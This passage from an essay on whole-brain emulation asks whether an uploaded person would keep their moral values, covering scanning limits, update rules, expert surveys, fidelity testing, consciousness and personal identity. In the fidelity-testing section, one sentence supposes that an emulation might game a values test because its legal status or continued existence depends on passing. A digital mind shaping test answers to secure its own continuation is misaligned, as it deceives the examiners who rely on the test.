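Some of this chemistry can be recovered. The technique that swells brain tissue for light microscopes also lets technicians attach coloured labels to particular proteins. According to djbinder's memo, they can label four to six proteins in one pass and up to about 20 by staining the tissue repeatedly. Schons has warned that hundreds of molecular labels might be necessary. A team that chose the wrong 20 could not label others afterwards, because the scan would have destroyed the brain.

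Engineers would probably fill gaps in the scan with typical biological details. If they could recognise a type of neuron from its shape, they could give it the receptors that such neurons usually have. This might produce a healthy, sensible mind, but it would make the emulation more like an average person. If a man's unusual horror of violence came partly from unusual receptors, his emulation would have only an ordinary distaste for it.

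Random errors in a scan may matter less than consistent ones. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses. The neurons still responded most strongly to lines at much the same angle as before. Brains seem to have spare capacity, at least for seeing, so scattered missed connections might do little harm. Linssen and Koene are more worried and think such omissions could add up and erase or distort memories. But spare capacity does not protect against an error that affects every synapse of one kind in the same direction, and missing chemical information is likely to cause such errors.

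### Why the worm still resists

People usually cite the worm *C. elegans* as evidence that wiring is not enough, because biologists mapped its wiring forty years ago and nobody has managed to emulate it. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student at this MIT brain research centre, concludes that the wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain.

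This conclusion is slightly stronger than the evidence allows, because a failure to build something can result from poor methods or too few researchers as well as from missing information. Shiu's fly model also shows how useful a map can be. Still, forty years is a long time to go without success on such a small animal, and the fly model's successes involve reflexes that are similar in every fly. Moral values are partly learned and differ from person to person, so wiring alone is much less likely to capture them.

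Deng wants to supplement the worm's map with the chemical signature of each connection and with recordings from the whole animal as it behaves. The recordings would be harder to collect from a person. Even good recordings fit many explanations, because models with different internal settings can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to stimulate neurons one by one and observe how the others respond. That is feasible in a transparent worm with 300 neurons, but no one can do it across a living human brain.

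### Frozen weights

In an artificial neural network, the "weights" are the strengths of the connections. Engineers normally set them during training and don't change them while the network is in use. A brain doesn't separate training from use, because using it changes it. Most brain models nevertheless keep the long-term strength of every synapse fixed, like a trained network, while calculating how signals travel through the map, so djbinder describes them as having frozen weights.

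The brain changes on several time scales, and the slower changes involve more complicated molecular machinery that scientists understand less well. The table's first two columns follow djbinder's memo, and the third gives rough illustrations of what each change might contribute to moral life.

| Time scale | What changes | A moral use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | a neuron responds to its inputs | recoiling from a cruel suggestion |
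| Up to a few seconds | synapses briefly strengthen or weaken | following what a friend is saying |
| Minutes to hours | synapses change strength for longer | remembering a promise made that morning |
| Days to weeks | synapses form and disappear | slowly forgiving someone |

A frozen emulation would have what is in the first row and perhaps the second. djbinder thinks it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. In that time it could answer a question about a lost wallet, and it might well answer as the original person would have. It could not keep a promise for long, because it would soon forget making it. It also could not come to regret a decision. This would be worse than ordinary amnesia, since people with amnesia can usually still learn habits and skills.

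An emulation that is meant to go on living therefore needs update rules, the biological rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience. If engineers included these rules but got them slightly wrong, djbinder expects that the emulation would still be coherent but would drift away from the original person, as someone might after taking a drug for a long time. It would be recognisably similar, but with changes in its personality and in how it learned and handled emotion.

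The memo's evidence is that small molecular changes have noticeable effects. Antidepressants that act on serotonin alter how people process emotion, while benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and lack of sleep impair memory formation. Changing a single amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects how people think. But patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. djbinder infers that moment-to-moment signalling is robust and that the update rules are delicate.

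The evidence supports the broad claim that getting the brain's chemistry slightly wrong can change a person's emotional reactions without making the person incoherent. It doesn't clearly separate effects on signalling from effects on long-term learning. Citalopram changed volunteers' judgements after a single dose, which is more likely to be an effect on signalling. The sedatives and the lost sleep are better examples of effects on learning because they directly affect what people remember afterwards.

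The comparison with drugs, if it holds, is fairly reassuring about moral values. Many people take antidepressants for years and still believe that lying is wrong. But a person on medication has a working brain that adjusts to the drug, whereas an emulation with faulty update rules might not adjust properly. djbinder also mentions that wrong rules could push an emulation into states that no biological brain can enter, and experience with drugs would be no guide to those states.

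Finding the right rules would be a large project. Researchers would need to know how each type of neuron, in a given state and with given inputs, changes over a given time. Since they can't watch this happen at every synapse of a living brain, they could grow human neurons in dishes, wait one to three months for them to mature, stimulate them, kill them at a chosen moment and examine them. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, and according to the memo, nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron.

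Computer simulations of the molecules inside a synapse might eventually replace some of these experiments, but they are extremely slow at present. In one benchmark that djbinder cites, simulating ten seconds of activity in a single dendritic spine (the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse sits) took about ten days on one machine, and the model covered only one of the chemical pathways involved.

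Researchers might need to do much of this work only once. djbinder argues that people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in their update rules. If so, engineers could combine rules worked out from donated cells with a scan of a particular person. The COMT example shows that the rules can't be identical in everyone, but engineers might be able to correct for this by using the person's genome to work out which versions of each protein their neurons make. No one can yet derive a set of update rules from a genome.

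### What neuroscientists, doctors and practitioners think

The best survey of expert opinion is about memory. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports answers from 312 neuroscientists, collected in the second half of 2024. Of these, 33 came from a list of specialists in the physical traces of memory, and 279 had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, rather than of molecular details.

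When asked what someone would have to measure to read a memory out of a motionless brain, a majority of survey respondents thought the measurements would include at least some of the types and locations of individual molecules. This is compatible with the apparently strong support for wiring maps if synapse strength is what matters and molecules are the way to measure it.

The survey then asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions, using chemicals to fix its structure and then deep cooling. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that it would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, though answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median chance that an emulation would accurately reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40% if researchers had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded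 from the same animal before it died. The respondents evidently thought that even a very detailed structural map would leave out something about the individual that recordings could supply.

These are estimates of what is possible in theory. On timing, the median respondent gave even odds of a human emulation by about 2125, much later than the "few decades" that people working on brain emulation tend to suggest.

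Only 7% of the conference group and 12% of the memory specialists replied, and about a quarter of those who started the survey did not finish. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply. The researchers are not neutral. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which is devoted to preserving people after death, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book on why death should be abolished. Some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation". The memory specialists' median estimate for decoding memories was 30%, compared with 50% for the others, but with so few specialists the difference may be due to chance.

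People who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later, are more confident about structure. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 of them to answer a questionnaire in 2025, and 22 did. Of the 21 who gave a standard answer to the question about connections and strengths, 17 agreed. Seventeen also said that being able to trace the connections in samples of a preserved brain would make them more than 95% confident that the information critical for personal identity and most long-term memories had survived. Four said that no such measurement would persuade them. Respondents thought emulation was the proposed revival method most likely to be developed first, but disagreed about whether it would really bring the person back. The researchers found respondents through their own networks and a biostasis conference, and they acknowledge that people in the field are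 likely to be more optimistic than other scientists.

Doctors are less hopeful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American physicians to imagine a patient whose brain was preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest and looked intact down to its synapses and key molecules. The physicians estimated the chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information needed for "long-term memory and personality", enough that revival might one day be possible. The median was 25.5%. Physicians who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, but this could be because the subject attracts people who already believe in it. The respondents were volunteers on a paid survey website who could see the topic in the survey's title, and most doctors have no special knowledge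 of how brains store memories.

The physicians' question comes closest to values because it mentions personality. The neuroscientists answered questions about memory, so their 40% doesn't automatically apply to values. Patients with frontotemporal dementia often remember their lives well even though their conduct changes drastically, so an emulation might have excellent recall but lack the original person's kindness. In other ways, values may be easier to capture than memories. A few wrong synapses might erase a password, but a lifelong dislike of bullying has probably left traces throughout the brain. An emulation may therefore be more likely to keep the person's knowledge of right and wrong than their memory of particular facts.

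The McGovern Institute also collected the views of six of its researchers. Ila Fiete, who studies how brains compute, thinks transferring consciousness to a machine could be possible, but that no one has shown how to work out the function of every neuron in a whole brain. Her student Catherine Liang says the necessary level of detail is an open question. Jeffrey Brown, who uses AI to map brain circuits, says scientists don't agree on what would count as good enough, and he fears that people will hand over their health or decision-making power to a digital model that isn't really them. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how such a transfer could be done, mostly because of the problem of consciousness. Six people from one institute, five of whom work in the same two laboratories, are too small and closely connected a group to represent the field, but even these colleagues have no agreed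 standard that an emulation would have to meet.

### Whether values need a body

The sixth McGovern researcher, Caitlin Lienkaemper, objects to the idea of living as a computer program. "I'm my body as much as I am my thoughts," she says. Her objection is about what makes a life meaningful, so someone could agree with it and still think an emulation would be honest or kind. A narrower objection is that moral values depend on the body. The heart, gut and glands constantly send the brain signals, and if these help deter people from harmful acts, a brain copied without its body might lose part of what makes harming people feel wrong.

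The standard reply is that a simulated body would be enough. The heart affects the brain indirectly, through nerve signals and chemicals in the blood. If a program supplied the same inputs at the right moments, the emulated neurons would respond as they would to a real heart. Linssen and Koene assume that an emulation would have such a body, either simulated or robotic.

This reply works in principle, but it adds to what engineers must model. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the link between brain and body would have to carry hormones and other chemical signals as well as sights, sounds and movements. They leave open whether an emulation needs the entire body or only the brain. A brain scan also does not record how sensitive this woman's adrenal glands were or how fast her pulse rose when she was ashamed, so a project would need to measure those things while she was alive or give her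 emulation a typical body.

Simulating a typical body would get some bodily signals wrong, but an adult's moral outlook probably doesn't depend on getting every one right. People who are paralysed from the neck down lose much of the signalling between brain and body, and they don't generally become callous. The comparison is imperfect because they keep their hormones and some of the nerves to their internal organs. The body's role in strong emotion is harder to dismiss, and an emulation with a sluggish simulated pulse might be a little calmer than it should be about hurting someone.

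A larger change could come from losing bodily needs. An emulation might never be hungry, ill or physically tired unless somebody programmed it to be. Linssen and Koene expect that needs, desires and goals could all shift when someone leaves their biological body. A woman who gives to food banks because she remembers being hungry may feel less strongly about it after ten years without an appetite. Her values could change in this way even if the emulation were accurate, because her circumstances would be different.

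### Testing for fidelity

Linssen and Koene work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes mind uploading. They assume uploading is feasible, but their proposals for testing fidelity don't depend on that assumption. Every choice in building an emulation involves a trade-off between accuracy and resources. For example, computers advance a simulation in small steps of time, and halving the step roughly doubles the work. If the steps are too long, simulated neurons start to fire in unison when they shouldn't. Engineers can't tell from the equations alone how much of this error a mind can tolerate, so Linssen and Koene want tests to guide them.

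Some of their tests measure the network's activity, such as how often neurons fire, how regular the intervals between firings are, and how the network reacts to a stimulus. Others examine the person and include puzzles, memory tasks, language tests, measures of social understanding and helpful behaviour, and questions about private memories. The aim is for the emulation to match the original's scores, even the bad ones, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

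By the same logic, a test of moral values should look for the person's faults as well as their virtues. If a man cheats at cards, his emulation should too. If it always plays fair, the engineers have failed to copy him accurately, even if his friends prefer the change.

Suppose a woman answers 100 hard moral dilemmas twice, a month apart, and gives the same answer to 92 of them. Her emulation can't reasonably be expected to match her more often than she matches herself, so 92 is the best score to hope for. Suppose also that a typical person of her age and background agrees with her on 80. An emulation that agrees with her on 84 does four points better than that person, which is a third of the 12-point gap between 80 and 92. With only 100 questions, luck could easily account for those four points, so a real test would need many more questions and would concentrate on those where her answers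 are unusual.

The engineers must not see the scanned person's answers to the test dilemmas in advance. They will adjust many of the emulation's settings until it behaves properly, and if they adjust them to match her answers, a high score won't show that the emulation has her values. A chatbot trained on those answers could also get full marks. An independent examiner should therefore withhold some of the dilemmas until the emulation is finished.

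Testing motivation requires choices that involve a sacrifice. The experiment in which people squeezed a handle to earn money for a stranger would be a good model, but an emulation whose simulated muscles never tired would appear exceptionally generous. Comparing how hard it works for itself and for the stranger helps, because a general error in tiredness should affect both. Even so, the sacrifice would have to be something the emulation minds, such as an hour of boredom or the loss of money it needs to keep its computer running.

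An emulation might also try to pass the test because it may believe that its legal status, or even its continued existence, depends on the result. Linssen and Koene note that people taking tests sometimes exaggerate or present themselves well without realising it, and that examiners can include questions designed to catch inconsistent answers. Examiners could also test an emulation without its knowledge, by restarting it from a saved copy and placing a lost wallet in its path on what seemed to be an ordinary day, though it may not be acceptable to do this to someone.

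Reflective endorsement takes longer to test. The examiner would have to ask the emulation about a decision, wait a week, and ask whether it still stood by that decision, so a frozen emulation couldn't take the test.

Waiting matters for other reasons too. An afternoon of questions would test moment-to-moment signalling and some short-term memory, so an emulation with badly wrong update rules could pass. The examiner would not learn whether it could forgive an insult over several months, take in a new moral lesson, or stay patient with a difficult relative after the hundredth telephone call. The questions would also miss rare situations, such as an employer ordering someone to falsify a safety report, where most people never find out what they would do.

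A late test has the opposite weakness, because the emulation's new life may have affected the results. Linssen and Koene expect uploading to change people's goals, so they suggest giving the first tests straight after the procedure. If the emulation scores well on the first day and badly a year later, the cause could be faulty update rules or a year of very strange experiences. A scientist would normally compare it with the original person over the same year, but a destructive scan makes this impossible.

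Animal experiments could answer part of this question. Researchers could measure a lasting individual trait in a fly, such as a preference for turning left, then scan the fly and check whether its emulation has the same preference after a simulated week. This would show whether the method can preserve a stable disposition of an individual brain, which no one has yet demonstrated.

Engineers could run several copies of a human emulation from the same scan, with slightly different settings, and give them the same experiences. Linssen and Koene recommend this kind of comparison for checking technical choices such as the length of the time step. If the copies still made the same hard choices after a year, small errors in the settings would probably not matter much. If they disagreed, the engineers would know that those settings affected moral values, but not which copy was closest to the original.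 The test would also raise a serious ethical problem, because each copy might be a person with a claim not to be switched off afterwards.

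## Would an emulation be conscious, and must it be to hold moral values?

Fidelity tests compare an emulation's activity and behaviour with the original person's, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the emulation feels anything. Philosophers call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, for example when it tastes coffee or feels ashamed. An emulation without conscious experience might return a lost wallet and explain why that was right, but it is unclear whether it would care about the owner.

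Nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness or an accepted explanation of how brains produce it. Chalmers describes two main positions. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of, while biological theorists think that only living things can be conscious. Only around a third of respondents to a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted functionalism, according to the Meditations on Digital Minds blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*.

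### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers defends functionalism with a thought experiment about a functional isomorph, a system whose parts play the same causal roles as the parts of the original brain. In it, surgeons upload a woman gradually by replacing her neurons with chips. Each chip gives exactly the outputs that the neuron would have given, so she talks and acts as she would have without the surgery. She said she was conscious at the start, and she still says so when no neurons remain. Her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed throughout.

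If her consciousness vanished suddenly, then replacing one neuron with a chip ended a full mental life. Chalmers asks what would happen if the surgeons replaced that neuron in ten smaller steps. Either her consciousness would fade over the ten steps, or it would vanish at one of them, and the surgeons could divide that step again. A defender of sudden loss eventually has to say that someone's entire experience depends on one tiny part of one cell, which is very hard to believe.

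If her consciousness faded, at some stage she might see only in black and white or have no experience of sound. She would still sort red apples from green ones and praise the colours of a sunset, and she would probably believe that nothing had changed. She would be rational and attentive, yet badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that her consciousness would most likely remain.

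This doesn't yet show that her experiences would stay the same. Chalmers argues that they would, using another thought experiment called "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). A switch passes control of her body back and forth between her brain and a silicon duplicate. If red looked different to the duplicate, the colour she saw when looking at a tomato would change with each flick of the switch, yet she would never notice, which he finds implausible. If the argument works for colours, it should also work for shame and compassion.

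### Gaps in the replacement argument

Chalmers assumes that a computer can calculate everything relevant that a neuron does. If some part of the brain does something no computer can calculate, a digital isomorph is impossible and his argument doesn't apply.

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) describes the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. Someone who believes that consciousness depends on living tissue will expect it to fade as the tissue is replaced. The woman might not notice, because people often miss changes in their experience. But people usually see a missed change once somebody points it out, whereas she would miss hers however carefully she looked. Most patients with frontotemporal dementia also have little insight into how they have changed, but their disease has visibly affected their behaviour, and the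 woman's behaviour is unchanged. Block's objection shows that fading is possible, which Chalmers accepts, but not that it is likely.

A more practical objection is that no chip could do a neuron's job. Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes this objection using work by Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao. One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes straight through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism, and a chip has no metabolism. If the chips left such things out, the woman's behaviour would change, and we would have no reason to assume that her consciousness stayed the same.

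An emulation could also simulate nitric oxide and metabolism, but it would still be an approximation. The replacement argument is about perfect duplicates, so it shows less about any emulation that engineers might actually build. It can't rule out that an error that made the woman slightly clumsier would also end all her experience, though that would be odd.

### Whether a simulation could be the real thing

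In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese operating water pipes with a valve for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man follows instructions about which valves to open, so that water flows as signals would in that brain, and the system produces correct answers in Chinese. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood any Chinese. He compared this to a computer model of a storm, which gets nothing wet, and concluded that copying the pattern of neural firing does not copy the brain's power to produce understanding.

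Functionalists reply that the man is only a component, and nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese either. Chalmers points out that we have no more idea how living cells could be conscious than how silicon could, so the strangeness of the idea that a system of pipes could understand anything is a poor guide to whether it's true.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a 2014 reply to Chalmers, compared uploading to simulating photosynthesis, which produces no sugar however accurate the model is. SelfAwarePatterns' *Massimo Pigliucci’s pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014), a blog post, answers that a brain's product is bodily movement, which a simulated brain could also produce if connected to the right machinery. This is a good answer about behaviour, but it doesn't show that a simulated brain could produce experience in the same way. Chalmers replies that some properties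 depend only on organisation, so a simulated computer is a computer, while others don't, so a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. The photosynthesis example therefore leaves open whether consciousness is more like computing or wetness, and Chalmers uses the replacement argument to conclude that it is more like computing.

IEET, a technology ethics institute, published a reconstruction of Pigliucci's broader argument, in which a conscious upload is possible only if we know how to create a functional isomorph, we don't know how, and so a conscious upload is not possible. The first premise is wrong as stated, because something can be possible before anyone knows how to do it, as building a telephone was in 1800.

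Jaeger (2026), in *The Cyborg Myth*, accuses believers in uploading of confusing a model with the thing it models. A carpenter can replace a ship's plank by matching its material and shape, but a neuron is a living cell that builds and maintains itself, and what it does depends on its history and surroundings. Jaeger argues that nobody can list all its possible functions in advance, even in principle, because the processes in a cell continually create one another and the rules they follow. A chip built to perform any finite list of functions might therefore leave out something that matters. He accepts that computers can simulate a cell's behaviour, but not that they can capture everything it might ever do.

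Even if Jaeger is right about cells, an emulation may need only the neuron functions that affect how this person thinks and feels, and these may be far fewer than all the possible ones. Patients recover from deep-cooling operations that stop their brain's electrical activity, which counts against his claim that surgeons couldn't pause a brain to swap its parts because any interruption would be lethal. His point about maps is fair if it means that a description stored on a disk isn't a mind. But a running emulation is also a physical process, and the fact that somebody designed it from a map doesn't show that it lacks experience.

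### Hardware and life

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives another reason for doubt. On this theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system constrain one another as a whole, a quantity called Φ (phi). The program a computer runs makes no difference in itself. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) note in *Position* that ordinary computers lack the physical structure that a high Φ requires, so an emulation on such a machine could reproduce every signal in a person's brain without being any more conscious than a spreadsheet program.

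Chips wired together like her neurons might still be conscious. She could therefore be conscious while the chips were in her skull and stop being conscious when engineers moved the same processing to a data centre, without any change in what she said. Anyone who finds fading implausible should find this implausible too. Critics also doubt that Φ measures consciousness. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

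Seth's own view, biological naturalism, is that consciousness depends on being alive. In a computer, the software is separate from the hardware, so any suitable machine can run the same program. Seth thinks brains have no such division, because their activity constantly alters their wiring and chemistry, which alter the activity in turn. He describes how the engineer Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure computer chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others worked only at a particular room temperature. Copying a circuit's design to another chip would not have been enough to preserve what it did.

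Seth also argues from energy use. A digital computer spends energy correcting errors so that a program gives the same result on any machine. Brains use so little energy that they probably don't work this way, and whatever they compute may be inseparable from the tissue that computes it. A digital simulation of the tissue would then be a different kind of computation, and nobody could guarantee that it was exact. But people remain conscious through fevers, drunkenness and old age, all of which disturb the brain substantially, so it isn't clear why a simulation would have to be exact to be conscious. Seth says that his arguments don't disprove the view that consciousness is a form of computation.

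The blog post summarises replies to Seth's article from several commentators who think he hasn't shown which feature of life matters for consciousness. Leonard Dung says Seth needs to identify a feature that consciousness requires and only living systems can have. Matthias Michel points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast also have some of the features Seth proposes, and that a body keeps regulating itself under general anaesthesia. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could maintain and regenerate itself. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, is more sympathetic and calls the view indispensable to the science of AI consciousness, but he also thinks most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things. These replies leave biological naturalism possible but poorly supported.

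### What experiments can contribute

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, points out that whether an emulation could be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is true. On one theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it; on another, when the whole brain can use it for reasoning, speech and action. A good emulation could meet either condition, but it could not be conscious on a biological theory in which consciousness needs the brain's own electrical and chemical machinery.

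Mandelbaum takes one argument for the biological theory from Block, who relies on an experiment from 1960. Participants briefly saw three rows of four letters. They could name only three or four of the twelve letters, but if a cue indicated a row after the letters disappeared, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. They seem to have consciously seen all twelve letters, though they could report only a few. Block concludes that people are conscious of more than the rest of the mind can use, so theories that define consciousness by use must be wrong.

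However, the experiment is weak evidence against emulation. Participants could have reported any row until they chose one, and a functionalist might say this made every row available enough. And if the experience of the unreported letters depended on activity in the visual parts of the brain, an accurate emulation would reproduce that activity too.

Mandelbaum also cites the effects of hormones and neuromodulators, which a wiring map leaves out. He concludes that supporters of emulation must either accept the biological theory or admit that the functions that matter lie below the level of whole neurons, which would make emulation much harder. In Overcoming Bias' *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that almost everyone in the field already expected wiring to be insufficient. Mandelbaum's point also doesn't show that an emulation with the chemistry included would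 be unconscious.

Bekkers and Ciaunica reject the replacement argument because they think that experience is fundamental to reality and that a living, self-maintaining body is how an individual mind appears from the outside. On this view, each chip would cut off a little of the woman's mind. They predict that her thoughts would come to feel mechanical or foreign, and that eventually only a "speaking automaton" would remain. As partial support, they cite research on artificial limbs, including one user's comparison of wearing a prosthesis to attaching a dead thing to a living body.

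An artificial leg doesn't send the brain the same signals as a real one, so functionalists would also expect it to feel strange. Bekkers and Ciaunica say that a person whose behaviour and self-reports didn't change after complete replacement would be evidence against their view. But on their account the chips preserve behaviour, which includes talking about one's experience. If the woman complained that her thoughts felt foreign, the chips would have failed to copy her neurons' functions. If she didn't complain, she would be behaving as she should with perfect copies, whether or not she felt anything. Either way, the experiment couldn't separate their view from Chalmers's.

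A perfect isomorph would therefore probably be conscious, since the objections mostly show that one would be hard to build or that we can conceive of one that isn't conscious. The case for consciousness is weaker for an approximate emulation on ordinary computers, which is what engineers are likely to build.

### Guilt that nobody feels

If the biological theorists are right, the woman's emulation would feel nothing even if it worked perfectly. It would still have a working copy of the tissue that the patients with ventromedial damage had lost, so it would not resemble them. A cruel suggestion would raise its simulated pulse and make it refuse. After breaking a promise, it would show all the effects of guilt without feeling guilty. It would keep returning to the subject, apologise, and take more care next time.

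Evidence from brain injuries can't settle whether moral values require feeling, because the injuries remove both the feeling and its effects. The answer depends partly on what it means to value something.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued that to value something is to see oneself as having reasons to hold certain attitudes towards it and to treat it in certain ways. An emulation could meet much of this definition without feeling anything. It could treat a stranger's loss as a reason to hand in a wallet, weigh that reason against being late for work, and change its mind when given a better argument. Dreamless sleep gives this view some support, because a person who values honesty still values it while she is asleep and feels nothing.

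But she can wake up, and then she will mind if someone lies to her. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that valuing something includes a tendency to feel certain emotions about it. Most people would doubt a man who said his friend mattered to him but who would feel nothing if the friend died. The unconscious emulation would show every outward sign of grief, such as weeping at the funeral and cancelling its plans for the week. Whether it meets Scheffler's condition depends on whether an emotion consists of its effects on thought and behaviour or of the experience that normally comes with them.

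Immanuel Kant described a man whose sorrows have extinguished his sympathy but who still helps people from duty, which Kant thought gave his actions genuine moral worth. The example suggests that moral commitment doesn't require warmth towards others. It doesn't show that commitment is possible without consciousness, since the man presumably feels his sadness and the effort of helping.

Mandelbaum goes further, arguing that unconscious emulations might have no desires or beliefs at all. Desire seems to involve feeling a certain way, so something that felt nothing might want nothing. Many philosophers think that only minds with desires can have beliefs, because part of a belief's role is to combine with desires to produce action. On that view, emulations that wanted nothing would have no beliefs either. They would be "giant calculators", and Mandelbaum doubts that anyone could motivate them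 to work.

Hanson answers that an emulation behaves like its original by definition, so an employer could hire and supervise it in the same way. Employers already cannot check whether their staff's motives are real. A reader commenting on his post objects that Mandelbaum was discussing a copy of the connectome alone, which might well act differently from the original, for instance by being sluggish where the person was energetic. This is a fair reading of Mandelbaum. Hanson's reply still works for an emulation that fully reproduces behaviour, but whether someone conscious is making the promises matters more to a husband than to an employer.

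Bekkers and Ciaunica argue that an AI cannot care because it cannot die. This argument fits emulations poorly, since an emulation could die if someone deleted it and all its backups. People also care about many things that have nothing to do with their own survival, such as the treatment of animals they will never meet.

The table applies these views to an emulation that functions perfectly but feels nothing. If the emulation were conscious and had the same kinds of feeling as the original person, all three components could survive on every view.

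| Component of moral values | If reasons and dispositions are enough | If moral values need moral feelings | If every belief and desire needs feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an act wrong | survives | knowledge of the rules survives, but felt disapproval does not | lost |
| Motivation to act on the judgement | survives | the behaviour survives, but the concern behind it does not | lost |
| Endorsement on reflection | survives | checking for consistency survives, but regret and pride do not | lost |

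Some philosophers in the tradition of David Hume think that judging an act wrong is just feeling disapproval of it. They would regard even the moral judgement in the middle column as only an imitation. Most people, though, would probably accept that the emulation knew stealing was wrong, but hesitate to say that it cared about the victim.

In every column the emulation would still hand in the wallet, so people could rely on its conduct as much as they had relied on hers. But if it felt nothing, that would matter to the woman herself if she wanted someone to go on caring about the things she cared about. She couldn't find out by asking the emulation, because its copied brain would produce the same words as hers, and it would say it felt awful about a broken promise either way. If she had been scrupulously honest, an emulation without feelings wouldn't intend to deceive anyone, but it would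 be wrong each time it said it had one.

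## Would an emulation be the same person as the original?

Being exactly like someone is different from being that person. If a jeweller makes a widow a perfect replica of her stolen wedding ring, the thief still has the ring her husband gave her. Philosophers would call the two rings qualitatively identical, because they share all their qualities, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them.

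Chalmers makes the same point about people by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same conscious states and presumably the same moral values. But if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, though he allows that the twin's survival might be some consolation. An emulation could therefore keep all of a person's values, and act on them as reliably as that person did, without being the same person.

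Whether an emulation would be the same person as the original matters most if the scan destroys the original brain, as all current methods would. Either the person survives in a new form, or the technicians have killed them and made a very good copy. Philosophers who debate this usually assume that the emulation is accurate and conscious, because an emulation that felt nothing might not be a person.

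### Two opposed arguments

Chalmers gives an argument on each side. For the pessimistic one, suppose that technicians uploaded a man called Dave yesterday without harming his brain. There are now two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the old brain and body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. BioDave will think that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. He will expect to keep Dave's house and friends, and most people would probably take his side. The argument then runs:

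1. After nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the scan spares the brain, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it either.
3. So after destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

DigiDave comes from the same data in both cases, and it is hard to see how destroying a brain in another room could turn a copy into Dave. An optimist could reject premise 1 and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both of them are Dave, they must be the same person. That is hard to believe when they are in different places and only BioDave has a headache.

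Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to compare uploading to fission, in which surgeons separate the two halves of a brain and each half keeps working in its own body. Neither of the resulting people has a better claim to be the original. One could say that the original survives as both, although he is identical to neither, and that this kind of survival is what he should care about. Dave could then survive as DigiDave whether or not BioDave was still around, and it would not be bad news for him if the pessimist were right that he and DigiDave are not identical.

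For the optimistic argument, suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month with a silicon circuit that does the same job. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left. If Dave₀ is the man before the first operation and Daveₙ is the man after n months, then:

1. For every n from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

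Premise 2 only applies the rule that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Premise 1 is also hard to deny. If a critic claims that one month's operation kills Dave, Chalmers can divide the operation into smaller steps, as in his argument about consciousness, until the critic has to say that replacing one neuron is fatal, even though people lose neurons all the time without dying.

The argument has the same form as an old puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but taking one after another eventually leaves no heap. Similarly, Dave may survive slightly less with each operation. Chalmers answers that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so by this reasoning we may all be dying gradually. His answer is good but not decisive, because the body replaces old molecules with new ones of the same kind, while the surgeons replace living tissue with silicon.

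Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives over 100 months, he should also survive over a few hours, awake the whole time, with a single unbroken stream of consciousness. Chalmers considers such a stream an extremely strong reason to say that a person continues. It is difficult to see why minutes or seconds would be any different, and the limit is to replace the whole brain at once. This gives a further argument:

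1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. So Dave survives instant uploading.

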